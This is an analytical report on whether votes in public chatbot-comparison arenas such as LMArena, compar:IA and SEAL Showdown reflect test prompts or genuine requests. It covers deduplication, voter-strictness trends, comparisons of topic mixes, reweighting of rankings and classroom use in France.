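When both responses are correct, knowing the answer doesn't help a tester choose between them, so a tester who picks a winner is judging style. As models improve, both responses will be correct more often, and knowing the answer will help with fewer votes.

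Testers can also be wrong about the answer. For example, 9.8 is a larger number than 9.11, but version 9.11 of a piece of software comes after version 9.8. A tester with one meaning in mind may mark down a reasonable answer based on the other. And people who don't know an answer can often check it by running the code or adding up the bill, if they take the time before voting. The claim is most plausible for quick, moderately difficult factual questions that models still answer differently and users can't easily check.

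### Deduplication

Chatbot Arena's most direct remedy for repeated prompts is to limit how often the most common ones count. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, described the rule in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). It had noticed that many first-time users typed similar greetings. It took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 that were mostly greetings in different languages, and counted each at most 25 times in the ranking, so together they could contribute no more than about 25,000 votes.

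Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using a public log that flags frequently repeated prompts. About 115,000 of those votes, or 9%, were on flagged prompts. Users voted "both are bad" on 11.1% of the flagged prompts and 17.7% of the rest. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, but this difference suggests that the flagged ones were mostly easy, such as greetings, because questions that most models couldn't answer well would have produced more "both are bad" votes.

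The rule is a sensible fix for greetings, but it is less effective against shared test questions, which people word in many ways. The 2025 data contains 205 strawberry questions, well above the limit of 25, so either the rule treats each wording as a separate prompt or LMArena did not apply the same limit to that release. The rule also doesn't affect someone who sends one riddle to 20 pairs of models, and no rule about repetition can filter out a test that someone sends once.

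### Fresh prompts and repeat voters

LMArena's broader defence is that most prompts are new. This is a good reply to the worry that developers could train a model on a fixed set of questions, and the tiny overlap with popular benchmarks supports it. However, new prompts do not necessarily resemble ordinary use. If every visitor wrote a new riddle each day, all the prompts would be new but none would be organic requests. LMArena said in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a page it has since replaced, that it believed an open site would attract users who accurately reflect the wider public and its real uses, but the freshness study offers no evidence for or against that belief.

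LMArena also sees an advantage in people repeating a prompt, since each new battle tests different models on it and the same person judges them all by the same standard. The argument is reasonable, and a visitor who has already seen eight answers may also be better at judging the ninth and tenth.

Ten votes from one person on one prompt contain less information about models in general than ten votes from different people on different prompts. If the prompt suits one model, that model can benefit each time it appears. The problem is small when the model appears only once, but it grows when the site shows the model very often. Singh and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview in 34 of 100 battles they sampled on one day in February 2025. A tester who sent the same question to ten pairs that day would have expected to see the model three or four times. Testers also come to see new models,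 so repeated prompts and frequent appearances are likely to coincide.

The most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, an average of more than 50 votes each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may represent an office or a household rather than a person. In any given month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Frequent voters may be stricter or ask harder questions. Their consistency makes the votes more orderly, but they aren't necessarily typical of people who use chatbots.

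### Harder prompts or stricter voters?

Chen and colleagues tested whether people are becoming stricter judges of AI by comparing votes on pairs of models that did not change, such as dated versions that a vendor promises not to change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

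The researchers describe a vote with a simple rule. If q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts, then the voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Even if the models don't change, such votes can become more common because voters demand more (r rises) or notice more flaws (q falls). They can also become more common because people ask questions that these models answer badly, which lowers q even if the voters don't change.

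Chen and colleagues tested whether harder questions explained the rise, using labels that a language model had given to every prompt, including seven for qualities such as complexity and domain knowledge. The trend fell only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, when they controlled for these labels, the prompt's language and whether it involved code or mathematics. Among short English conversations labelled as easy, the trend was still 1.30 points a month. The kind of difficulty these labels capture therefore explains little of the rise.

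A labeller could easily mark a short trick question such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" as simple, yet most models got it wrong in 2024. If more people learned such questions over time, the share of "both are bad" votes would rise even among "easy" prompts. The log has no prompt text, so the researchers could not look for trick questions.

On August 7, 2024, in the last week of the data, daily traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped too. LMArena found the wave of strawberry questions at almost exactly the same time. Some of that week's apparent strictness may have come from people asking a question they knew most models got wrong. This can't explain the whole trend, which remained at 1.56 points a month when the researchers left that week out.

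The same voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time. Among identifiers active for at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so the change did not come only from harsher people joining the site. This is good evidence against a change in who votes as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a change in what they ask, because a tester whose favourite puzzle has become too easy has good reason to replace it with a harder one. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, but they may have come with trick questions they had read about elsewhere.

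Seventeen of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes showed a significant rise. When the researchers corrected each model's trend using the trend in other models' battles, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, so it is unlikely that the models were individually getting worse. This correction doesn't distinguish stricter voters from trickier prompts, because either would affect all the models at once.

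Chen and colleagues estimated how strong unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be to explain the trend. Under a standard assumption, they would need 36 times the influence of the measured features. But the measured features of prompts and conversations explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair of models. If a complete description of the prompts could explain 23%, unmeasured features with the same relative influence as the measured ones could remove the trend. Explaining 23% would be a lot for such a noisy vote, though whether two models both fail must depend heavily on the question.

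Stricter judging probably explains part of the rise, since it appears in so many subsets of the data. But the paper does not fully separate stricter judging from harder prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether voters raised their standards or examined the answers more closely. Either way, the effect on the ranking seems to have been small. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend, while "both are bad" became much more common.

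A cleaner test would hold the question fixed. The researchers came closest by looking only at frequently repeated prompts. The trend there was 1.61 points a month, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the mix of prompts within that group could still change. The researchers suggest comparing votes on identical prompts in the parts of the period for which Arena has released the text. Repeated test questions would be useful for this because thousands of people have typed nearly the same words and the correct answer has not changed.

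## Chatbot Arena prompts compared with ordinary chatbot requests

Repeated questions and greetings are the easiest test prompts to count. A broader approach is to compare all Arena prompts with what people ask chatbots elsewhere. The topics differ a great deal, but that could be because Arena attracts different people, who may still be asking for help with real work.

### The votes released in July 2025

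Jung and colleagues searched for strawberry questions in a dataset that LMArena published in July 2025. It contains about 140,000 conversations from April 17 to July 25, each with a vote and a set of category labels.

About a third of the recent prompts are hard prompts, meaning a language model judged them to meet most of seven criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge. Slightly more than half of the recent prompts are in English, compared with 77% in the data up to January 2024.

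Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic instead. They had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt, grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and arranged the clusters into 53 categories under eight broad headings. Software development and AI topics made up about 30% of the dataset. The researchers conclude that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented among Arena's voters.

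Shares like these depend on which model assigns the labels. In the 2025 data, the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell sharply, mainly because LMArena switched to a stricter labelling model.

Such errors can be large. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues from the site's own team tested a labelling model on creative writing. It caught 96.6% of the prompts that a reference model had called creative, but the reference model agreed with only 66.7% of its picks. The labelled share was therefore about 45% too high (0.966 / 0.667 ≈ 1.45). Together with the reported accuracy of 96.1%, these figures imply that the labelling model called about 11% of the prompts creative, while the reference model called only 7.5% creative. A gap of a few points between two datasets with different labellers could therefore be due to the labelling alone.

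### What follow-up votes can show

On May 27, 2025, LMArena launched an interface that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. The site reveals the models' names, picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context for the next prompt. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen. LMArena calls the sequence an evaluation session.

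About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. If the dataset includes every session's first vote, sessions averaged about 1.4 votes, and at most 43% had more than one. These figures may understate how often people keep voting on the new interface, because the dataset also covers almost six weeks before it launched.

The length of a session does not reliably show whether someone is doing real work or testing the models. Someone fixing a program might run the suggested code, paste in the error message and ask again, which makes the session long. But a tester might also continue, to see whether the models remember an instruction from three prompts earlier or to try a series of unrelated riddles. Someone who leaves after a single vote could be a translator who got a usable letter or a tester who saw both models fail.

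The text of a follow-up message is better evidence of a real request than the number of votes. A pasted error message suggests that the person tried to use the code, although a tester might run it too. The dataset includes a session identifier and the full conversation, so researchers could look for such messages. This would identify some real requests but miss those from the many people who got what they wanted the first time.

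LMArena counted only the first vote in each session on the new interface when it calculated the share of hard prompts, so that long sessions wouldn't get extra weight. Testers who repeat a question in new battles are still counted each time, because each new battle starts a new session. Jung and colleagues appear to have counted all the votes, so a long session about one program could add many entries to their software total.

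When LMArena included follow-up votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. LMArena suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is strong in longer conversations and found that Gemini models do better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. People who continue a conversation may also ask for different things from people who stop, but comparing the scores cannot separate these explanations.

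### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

The largest study of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by OpenAI staff. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages.

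By the end of the period, roughly 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, while writing and information seeking each accounted for about 24%. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages over the whole period. About 27% of messages in June 2025 were related to paid work, down from 47% a year earlier.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a very different mix of uses. Coding was the top use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's news article *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

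| | Arena | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jung and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues | The Decoder |
| Period | April to July 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Unit | Prompt with a vote | One message per sampled conversation | Conversation |
| Who is included | Visitors who voted | Logged-in adults on consumer plans | Claude.ai users and customers of Anthropic's API |
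| Share on software | About 30%, including AI topics | 4.2%, programming only | 35%, coding |

The rows do not match well. Arena's share includes questions about AI, some of which the ChatGPT study would put in another category. The ChatGPT sample leaves out business accounts, logged-out users, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Anthropic's sample includes requests sent through its API, which lets other software use Claude, so they may not come from someone typing in a chat window.

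The use of different categories for Arena and ChatGPT messages probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them. If every ChatGPT message labelled as data analysis (0.4%), general how-to advice (8.5%) or tutoring (10.2%) were really about software or AI, adding them to programming would bring the total to 23.3%, still below Arena's 30%. The true figure must be far lower, since people also ask for cooking advice and help with history homework. Some of the factual questions in the ChatGPT sample were surely about software, but it would take a very large number of them to close the gap.

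Arena's share of software prompts may have a simpler explanation than testing. If many of its visitors are programmers, as many of Claude's users seem to be, their everyday work alone could account for that share. Chatterji and colleagues likewise attribute part of the difference between ChatGPT and Claude to who uses them.

Programming is also moving from chatbots to coding tools that use the models through the API. The researchers suggest this shift as the reason technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a similar move from Claude.ai to the API. A study of chat messages will therefore miss much of the programming that people do with language models, and Arena's mix of prompts may be closer to overall use of these models than to use of ChatGPT.

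More recent reports make some of these comparisons easier. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separates conversations with Claude from API traffic and labels the kind of output each conversation produced. The conversation figures are the better match for Arena's text battles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the split between work and other use on consumer accounts followed earlier trends. The fastest-growing workplace tasks included content creation, health-related documentation and finding information, so there is little sign that ChatGPT's users are becoming more like Arena's.

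The next step is to apply one classifier to both sites. Chatterji and colleagues published most of their labelling instructions, and the text of the Arena conversations is public. Using the same labels would remove the mismatch between categories, leaving only differences in the people and the units.

### Real work and tests on the same topic

The topic of a prompt reveals little about why someone asked, so comparing topics would not separate tests from real requests even if the categories matched perfectly. A programmer who pastes in a broken function from work and a tester who asks for a Snake game both add to the software total. In principle, Arena could have seven times ChatGPT's share of programming with no test prompts at all, or exactly ChatGPT's mix of topics with only test prompts.

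Arena's own categories have the same limit, since Li and colleagues define a category by the skills a good answer requires. Their examples of hard prompts include what looks like a real question from someone who forgot to renew a student discount at the gym and wants to know whether they saved money. They also include what looks like a test, a request for a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE".

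The examples for mathematics are just as mixed. One person wants a timetable for catching a 6:30 a.m. flight, while another asks for "the billionth largest prime number". Taken literally, that number doesn't exist, because there is no largest prime to count down from. It could be a trick question, or the writer may have meant the billionth prime.

One pattern in Arena's data suggests that some prompts are real requests. Li and colleagues found that the share of hard prompts rises during the school year, and they suggest that students are asking about difficult homework. Testers have less reason to follow the school calendar, although some are students or university researchers whose free time depends on it.

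Studies of ordinary use don't fully separate test prompts from real requests either. Chatterji and colleagues label messages by whether they seem related to paid work, and Anthropic's January report (2026) labels Claude use as personal, educational or work. These labels are closer to a user's purpose than topic labels are, but the work label can also cover test prompts, such as those from an engineer testing models for an employer.

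Chatterji and colleagues also classified messages by what the user wanted. They found that 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to carry out a task and 11% did neither. One of their examples of asking for information is "Who was president after Lincoln?", which the classifier would label the same way whether a pupil or a tester sent it.

People also test chatbots during ordinary use. The ChatGPT study has separate categories for greetings and for questions about the model itself, and most of the people Itzhak and colleagues surveyed said they test models informally. A fair comparison would require knowing the share of prompts that are tests on both Arena and ChatGPT, and nobody has measured either.

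### Search Arena

A second tab on Arena's site shows how much the setting can change what people ask. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues launched the tab in March 2025 for models that can search the web (*Search Arena*, 2025). It had the same design and voting method as the main text arena. In seven weeks, 11,650 people had 24,069 conversations and voted on about half of them.

To find out how the prompts differed from those in the text arena, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 small samples from each and asked it to propose differences. Another model narrowed the list, and a third checked each proposed feature on 100 prompts the researchers had set aside.

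| What the prompt asks for | Search Arena | Text arena |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts about real people, events or products | 61% | 25% |
| Comparisons or buying advice for devices, software or services | 16% | 4% |
| Step-by-step solutions to puzzles, or explanations | 4% | 21% |
| Help with programming | 8% | 23% |
| Creative writing | 5% | 20% |

The samples are small, but the differences are larger than their margins of error. Assuming 100 prompts from each arena, the margin is about 13 points for the 36-percentage-point gap in current facts and about 9 points for the 17-point gap in puzzles and explanations.

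The experiment did not assign people to tabs at random, so the search tab may have attracted different visitors, or the same visitors may have saved their factual questions for it. The effect on the ranking is the same either way. The share of prompts asking for programming help was about a third as high on the new tab, although the world's need for such help had not changed. Arena's mix of prompts therefore depends partly on how the site is presented.

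The fall from 21% to 4% cannot be read as a fall in tests, because the category for puzzles also includes technical explanations, which students and engineers often need. People can also test a search model with current facts, such as the score of a match they have just watched. Daily traffic rose when model developers released major updates, which is consistent with testing, and dipped at weekends, which is consistent with work or study. People may have used the tab for both.

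Miroyan and colleagues also note that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. When three experts judged 100 of the battles, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to careless voting, but some probably arose because the experts did not know what the voter needed the answer for.

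### The tasks on Arena's front page

Arena's front page once gave visitors only an empty text box, but by late 2026 it also offered six ready-made tasks: create a landing page, build a dashboard, make a game, turn an uploaded image into code, build a full web application, and launch an online shop. All six involve building software. Some are large enough to be better suited to an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, than to a chatbot that replies once.

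Judging by Search Arena, these suggestions probably increase the share of software prompts. The front page gives no figures for how often visitors choose one or how the suggestions affect votes, so the size of the effect is unknown. The suggestions could have caused the 30% share in the July 2025 dataset only if the site was already showing similar ones at the time.

Their effect on the balance between tests and real requests is harder to guess. A shop owner might click on the storefront task and then describe their own shop. A curious visitor with nothing to ask can also now easily watch two models compete, which is a form of testing. Arena's description of the site refers to "real-world evaluation", which fits the shop owner much better than the curious visitor.

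Suggested tasks could also help researchers if Arena recorded which battles began with a click on a suggestion. Researchers could then compare votes from those battles with the rest, and see how many people replaced the suggested wording with details of their own project.

### Rankings by topic

Topic differences matter because they change how the models rank. Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each of their 53 categories, then calculated each ranking's correlation with the overall ranking.

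The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.60 for data processing and analysis, 0.70 for web frontend work (the part of a website that users see), and 0.76 for simple queries and quick facts. Small categories have noisier rankings, which lowers their correlations even if the models' true order is the same. The researchers smoothed the win rates to limit this, but some of the spread is probably still noise.

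Model rankings can change considerably by category. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. A language model that reviewed the votes attributed their wins to accuracy with structured data. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about voters' reasons.

Simple factual questions are a large part of what people ask ChatGPT, yet they are among the categories whose rankings correlate least with Arena's overall ranking. The suggested prompts on Arena's front page lean towards web frontend work. If they bring in many more such prompts, and if Arena counts those votes in its main ranking, the order of the models could change even though the models themselves have not.

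Li and colleagues earlier described the differences between Arena's broader categories as fairly small, with relatively high correlations throughout. Both findings can be true because a category as wide as coding averages over many kinds of work. In Jung and colleagues' data, it would combine prompts about servers, where the models rank almost exactly as they do across the whole site, with prompts about web pages, where the ranking differs more.

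Search Arena provides a cleaner example because it compares the same two versions of a model on different types of prompt. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the text arena with and without web search and collected 544 votes. The version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. Voters preferred the version with search on factual questions and leaned towards the other on tasks such as editing and summarising, but the latter difference was not statistically significant. The near-tie overall therefore depended on how many prompts of each type people sent.

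### Reweighting the votes

If the results for each category are available, anyone can recalculate a ranking for a different mix of prompts. Multiply a model's result in each category by that category's share of the target use, then add up the products:

reweighted result = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + … + sₙ × rₙ

Here r₁ is the model's win rate in the first category, s₁ is that category's share of the target use, and the shares add up to 1.

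Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of software prompts and 48% of all others. If 30% of prompts are about software, as in Arena, A's overall win rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.48 = 51.6%, so A leads. If only 4.2% are, as in ChatGPT, A's rate is 0.042 × 0.60 + 0.958 × 0.48 = 48.5%, so B leads. The win rates are invented and the two shares are only roughly comparable, but a difference this large in the mix of prompts is realistic.

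With more than two models, simple win rates can mislead because a model may have faced weaker opponents in one category than in another. It is better to weight each vote by its category's target share divided by that category's share on Arena, then fit the Bradley-Terry scores as usual. In this example, each software vote would count as 0.042 / 0.30 = 0.14 votes, and each other vote as 0.958 / 0.70 = 1.37 votes.

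The unequal weights reduce the result's precision as much as discarding about a quarter of the votes would. The loss is much larger when the target use depends on a category that is rare on Arena, because a few votes then decide the result.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose categories and give some of them extra weight. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried it. One found that a Kimi model had won all its battles in a category for mathematics education, but ignored the result because there were so few votes. Another found that some subcategories under a relevant heading were unrelated to the task.

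Reweighting by topic corrects only for differences in topic, not for whether voters were testing the models or needed an answer. Model A's 60% win rate on software in the earlier example could combine a 70% win rate on tests, which supplied 60% of the votes, with a 45% win rate on organic requests, which supplied the other 40% (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60). A developer who gave software all the weight would then choose A, although B does better on the requests developers need answered. Correcting this would require labeling each vote by purpose, and Arena could start collecting those labels by asking some voters whether they needed the answer.

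Until then, people can remove some tests by reading the prompts. One participant in the study was choosing a model for teaching mathematics and saw that a MiniMax model did badly in a subcategory on comparing decimal numbers. The participant gave this little weight because students could make such comparisons themselves. That subcategory probably contains many versions of the question about 9.11 and 9.8, so the decision also reduced the influence of a well-known test. People can remove a test this way only if it has a narrow topic of its own, which an old work task used as a test does not.

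## compar:IA, a public arena used by citizens and schools in France

Arena's large share of software prompts may come more from who visits the site than from its voting format. compar:IA, a French government site, uses much the same blind format for a broader audience, so comparing the two sites is a rough way to separate the effects of audience and format. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital affairs directorate, opened it to the public in October 2024. They want to teach people about language models and to collect French-language prompts and votes that others can study.

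### How the site works

Visitors to compar:IA don't need an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). They tick a box that lets the operators reuse their data, then write a prompt and compare two anonymous models much as they would on Arena. They can also react to individual messages. After they give their feedback, the site estimates how much energy the answers used.

The site had received more than 300,000 visitors and 600,000 prompts by February 7, 2026. About 89% of the data was in French. The paper also reports more than 250,000 votes, but this seems to combine votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages. The list of datasets from compar:IA shows 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions.

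### What people ask

Termignon and colleagues report the most common topics:

| Topic | Share of topic labels |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | 17.7% |
| Education | 14.3% |
| Business, economics and finance | 10.1% |
| Society, social issues and human rights | 6.9% |
| Entertainment, travel and hobbies | 6.7% |
| Politics and government | 6.4% |
| Culture and cultural geography | 5.4% |
| Arts | 4.7% |

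These are shares of labels, and a conversation can apparently have more than one. The topic counts add up to about 823,000, while the paper's language counts add up to about 401,000. If both cover the same conversations, the average conversation has about two topic labels, and roughly 36% of conversations have the science and technology label. The researchers suggest that heavy use in schools may explain why science and education lead the list.

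compar:IA has no separate category for programming, but Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, sorted its prompts by task using French keywords. About 7% of the 137,293 French votes they studied, all with a clear winner, were on requests for code. The keyword rules are untested and left about a third of prompts unclassified. Even if a third of the unclassified prompts were about software, the total would be about 18%, compared with roughly 30% for software and AI topics on Arena.

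The startup Bunka.ai, in partnership with compar:IA, produced the most detailed study of what people use the site for. *How French People Use AI in Everyday Life* (De Dampierre, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 175,000 questions and answers from 59,475 users. The team used Claude to propose categories from 5,000 conversations, then merged them into a shorter list. A Llama model then classified about 25,000 interactions, so the published shares come from that smaller sample.

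Learning accounted for 27% of interactions, advice for 19%, and content creation and information retrieval for 16% each. The team checked the labels by hand on only 50 interactions. Every task label the model assigned was correct, but it missed about a quarter of the labels people had assigned.

The list of tasks has no category for testing a model, so any test prompt had to be labelled as something else. In one interaction labelled as learning, the user asks how long the Earth takes to rotate once and to orbit the Sun, which could also be a test or a class exercise. The 78% therefore describes what the answers could be useful for, and many of those prompts may still have been tests.

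### How the site's design may shape prompts

compar:IA offers suggested prompts to help visitors who don't know what to type. De Dampierre warns that they may influence the choice of topics and tasks, but Termignon and colleagues found that visitors used them for less than 6% of queries. Removing every suggested prompt could therefore change a topic's share by only about 6 percentage points at most. The count may miss people who read a suggestion and then wrote something similar.

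The wording on compar:IA's front page may have a wider effect because every visitor sees it. The main slogan is "Don't trust the answers of a single AI", and the page invites people to compare answers, test the latest models and measure the energy their questions use. Someone could follow the slogan with an organic request, such as a tax question on which they want a second opinion, but "test the latest AI" directly invites evaluator-style prompts. The same page describes the data as corresponding to "real-life user tasks".

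Termignon and colleagues also worry that the emphasis on French may encourage more questions about French language and culture than people ask in daily life. One of de Dampierre's examples is a request for a 100-word story about a child who discovers an ancient tradition in Mayenne, a department in western France. A parent might want that story at bedtime, but the request would also be a good test of a model's knowledge of Mayenne.

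### Prompts written for class

Teachers use compar:IA in lessons, and the resulting prompts are neither clearly test prompts nor clearly real requests. In the Académie d'Orléans-Tours' *Un concours de prompts* ("A prompt contest"), pupils work in teams on an exam question. Each pupil writes a prompt, compares the two answers and keeps the better one. The team then compares its prompts and results.

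In the next round, every pupil gets the same new question, such as how emission quota markets deal with environmental harm. They write a prompt using a template that covers who they are, what they need, how examiners will mark the answer and which common mistakes to avoid.

These pupils are mainly learning how to write prompts, not trying to find out which model is better. They finish by discussing the correct answer, but they would not have asked the question without the lesson. It makes sense to treat class exercises as a third kind of prompt, written because a teacher asked for one. Someone labelling only the text would probably mistake such a prompt for a request for homework help. When 30 pupils send the same exam question in their own words, a search for duplicates could wrongly flag it as a popular test question.

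Other lessons explicitly have pupils test the models. The Académie de Versailles' *Sensibilisation des élèves à l’IA et à son usage pédagogique* has pupils use compar:IA to check whether AI answers are true and to see how much energy an exchange uses. In a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA ("AI duels"), groups discuss the models' answers. More than 1,400 potential facilitators have signed up for the workshop materials.

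Nobody has published a count of the prompts written in class, but the number could become large. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through Pix, a public service that teaches and certifies digital skills. Pix (2026) gives the same figure for the pupils who must take its two AI courses each year. However, Pix does not mention compar:IA in that announcement or in its guide for teachers, *L’essentiel sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). The figure is therefore better evidence of how many pupils will take the courses than of how many will use the arena.

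If one pupil in ten voted once, the courses would add 150,000 votes, about as many as the 149,000 in the list of datasets. Zilinskas and colleagues saw no sign of such an increase in late July 2026, when the site's counter showed a total of about 242,000. That total is slightly below the February figure, so the two probably measure different things, but 150,000 extra votes would still have been noticeable. Schools have until the end of the 2026–27 school year to phase in the courses, so more pupils may still use the site.

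Termignon and colleagues say that participation is voluntary and that the lack of rewards supports treating the data as spontaneous public engagement. That is reasonable for prompts from people who find the site at home, but not for prompts that pupils write because a lesson requires them.

### What the leaderboard can show

compar:IA has published a leaderboard since November 2025, with Bradley-Terry scores calculated from votes and message reactions. Termignon and colleagues describe the positions as indicative because they depend on the prompt distribution and on who chooses to take part. They also caution against using the ranking to choose a model for professional work, since people are reluctant to submit confidential work.

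The operators' privacy filter may further reduce the share of organic requests in the open data. It removes the roughly 5% of conversations in which a language model detects personal information, and a CV or a letter to a landlord is much more likely to contain such information than a riddle. But the effect must be small, because even if 30% of all prompts were tests and the filter removed none of them, their share would rise only to 31.6%.

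The treatment of formatting affects the ranks of individual models much more. By default, the live leaderboard adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. In July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In their own analysis, adjusting for formatting did not clearly change how well the ranking agreed with capability benchmarks. They recommend publishing the ranking both with and without the adjustment.

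They also found that bold text was less closely tied to winning in longer conversations. When two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text (by one standard deviation) had about a 54% chance of winning after a single prompt and 51% after several. This may be because people who continue a conversation are trying to get something done and so pay more attention to the content. But visitors choose whether to continue, so the difference could also come from the kinds of questions they ask.

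### Do visitors write shorter prompts to test models?

Termignon and colleagues warn that arena visitors may write "shorter, more simplified prompts" to test models instead of doing real tasks. The warning is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Their paper cites no source for it, does not report the length of prompts, and does not compare them with prompts from ordinary chatbots. Anyone could measure length from the text in the open data, but compar:IA lists no field for why someone wrote a prompt.

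Zilinskas and colleagues found that in 88.7% of the battles they studied, the user had sent only one prompt when they voted. Some users continued after voting, so between about 78% and 89% of conversations ended after one prompt. Short conversations fit the hypothesis, but someone with a simple real question, such as how long to boil an egg, also has no need to continue.

Users chose both models themselves in 19% of the votes. This suggests they wanted to compare those models, since a person who only wants a recipe has little reason to pick two. But a teacher could also tell a class which models to choose, so the 19% doesn't measure how many votes came from tests. Only about 5% of answers were shorter than 50 words, so greetings and one-line quizzes probably account for few of the votes.

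A simple first check would compare the length of compar:IA prompts with that of French prompts to an ordinary chatbot on the same topics and from the same period. The comparison would have to exclude class exercises, because long prompts from lessons like the one in Orléans-Tours could raise the average and hide a large number of short tests. Any remaining difference in length could still come from who uses each service rather than from the arena format.

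An experiment would be more convincing. The operators could randomly offer some visitors a single chatbot and others two hidden models, tell them which to expect before they type, and ask afterwards whether they needed the answer. They would need about 1,250 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in test prompts from 25% to 30%. The site averaged roughly 600 new visitors a day up to February 2026, so the experiment would be practical even if most people ignored the question.

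### Enthusiasts or the comparison format?

As a site for the general public, compar:IA should receive fewer tests than Arena if testing comes mainly from AI enthusiasts, but both sites should receive many if the format itself encourages testing. We can't tell yet which is true because nobody has measured the share of tests on either site. compar:IA's audience is also more like Arena's than its purpose suggests, since Termignon and colleagues say that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools.

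The much smaller share of programming suggests that subjects change with the audience, but the rankings change less. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the unadjusted rankings of 49 models that appear on both sites and found a correlation of 0.79. The correlation with Arena's French-only ranking was almost the same, at 0.78 for 40 models, so language probably doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

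The lessons provide better evidence about purpose. Pupils in the Versailles activity test models because the lesson tells them to, so testing doesn't require enthusiasm for AI. Pupils in the Orléans-Tours contest also see a pair of answers but write long, detailed prompts, so the format doesn't always lead to short tests. Both documents are lesson plans, and pupils may have typed something different.

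The instructions people read before typing may therefore matter as much as their interests or the number of answers on the screen. compar:IA could check this by inviting half of its visitors to "test the latest AI" and the other half to get a second opinion on something they need to know. If the first group wrote many more test prompts, the operators could reduce their number by changing the invitation while keeping the blind comparison.

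## Votes collected during ordinary use: SEAL Showdown and Copilot Arena

Before people type anything, Arena and compar:IA both invite them to compare models. Other platforms collect in-use votes from people who are already using a chatbot or code editor that occasionally offers two answers instead of one. These people usually don't know while writing a prompt whether it will lead to a comparison, so they have less reason to make up a prompt to test the models, which should reduce the share of test prompts. But each of these platforms also has its own users and product, and either could explain why its votes differ from Arena's.

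### How a SEAL Showdown vote works

Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its votes come from a chat app in which registered users can talk to models from many developers and switch between them at any time. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025) describes how the votes are collected.

During a conversation, the app periodically asks the user to compare two answers. The user can skip the comparison only before either answer appears, so the decision to skip can't depend on the answers. If the user accepts, the app sends the prompt to the model already in use and to another model. It shows both answers side by side without names, and the user chooses the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad".

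The app then reveals the models' names and continues the conversation from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie. It suggests switching to the winning model. A translator who votes for the better letter can therefore keep revising that letter with the model that wrote it. Arena's newer interface also carries the winning answer forward, but picks two new models for the next prompt.

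Because each comparison includes the model the user is already talking to, popular models could end up with most of the votes. To limit this, Scale's software first selects pairs of models that need more votes, then looks for users who are talking to one of the two. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in the app, but votes were spread more evenly than usage.

Scale calculates Bradley-Terry scores and adjusts them for whether a model was already in the conversation and for differences in answer length, formatting and loading time. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

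### What Showdown's users ask

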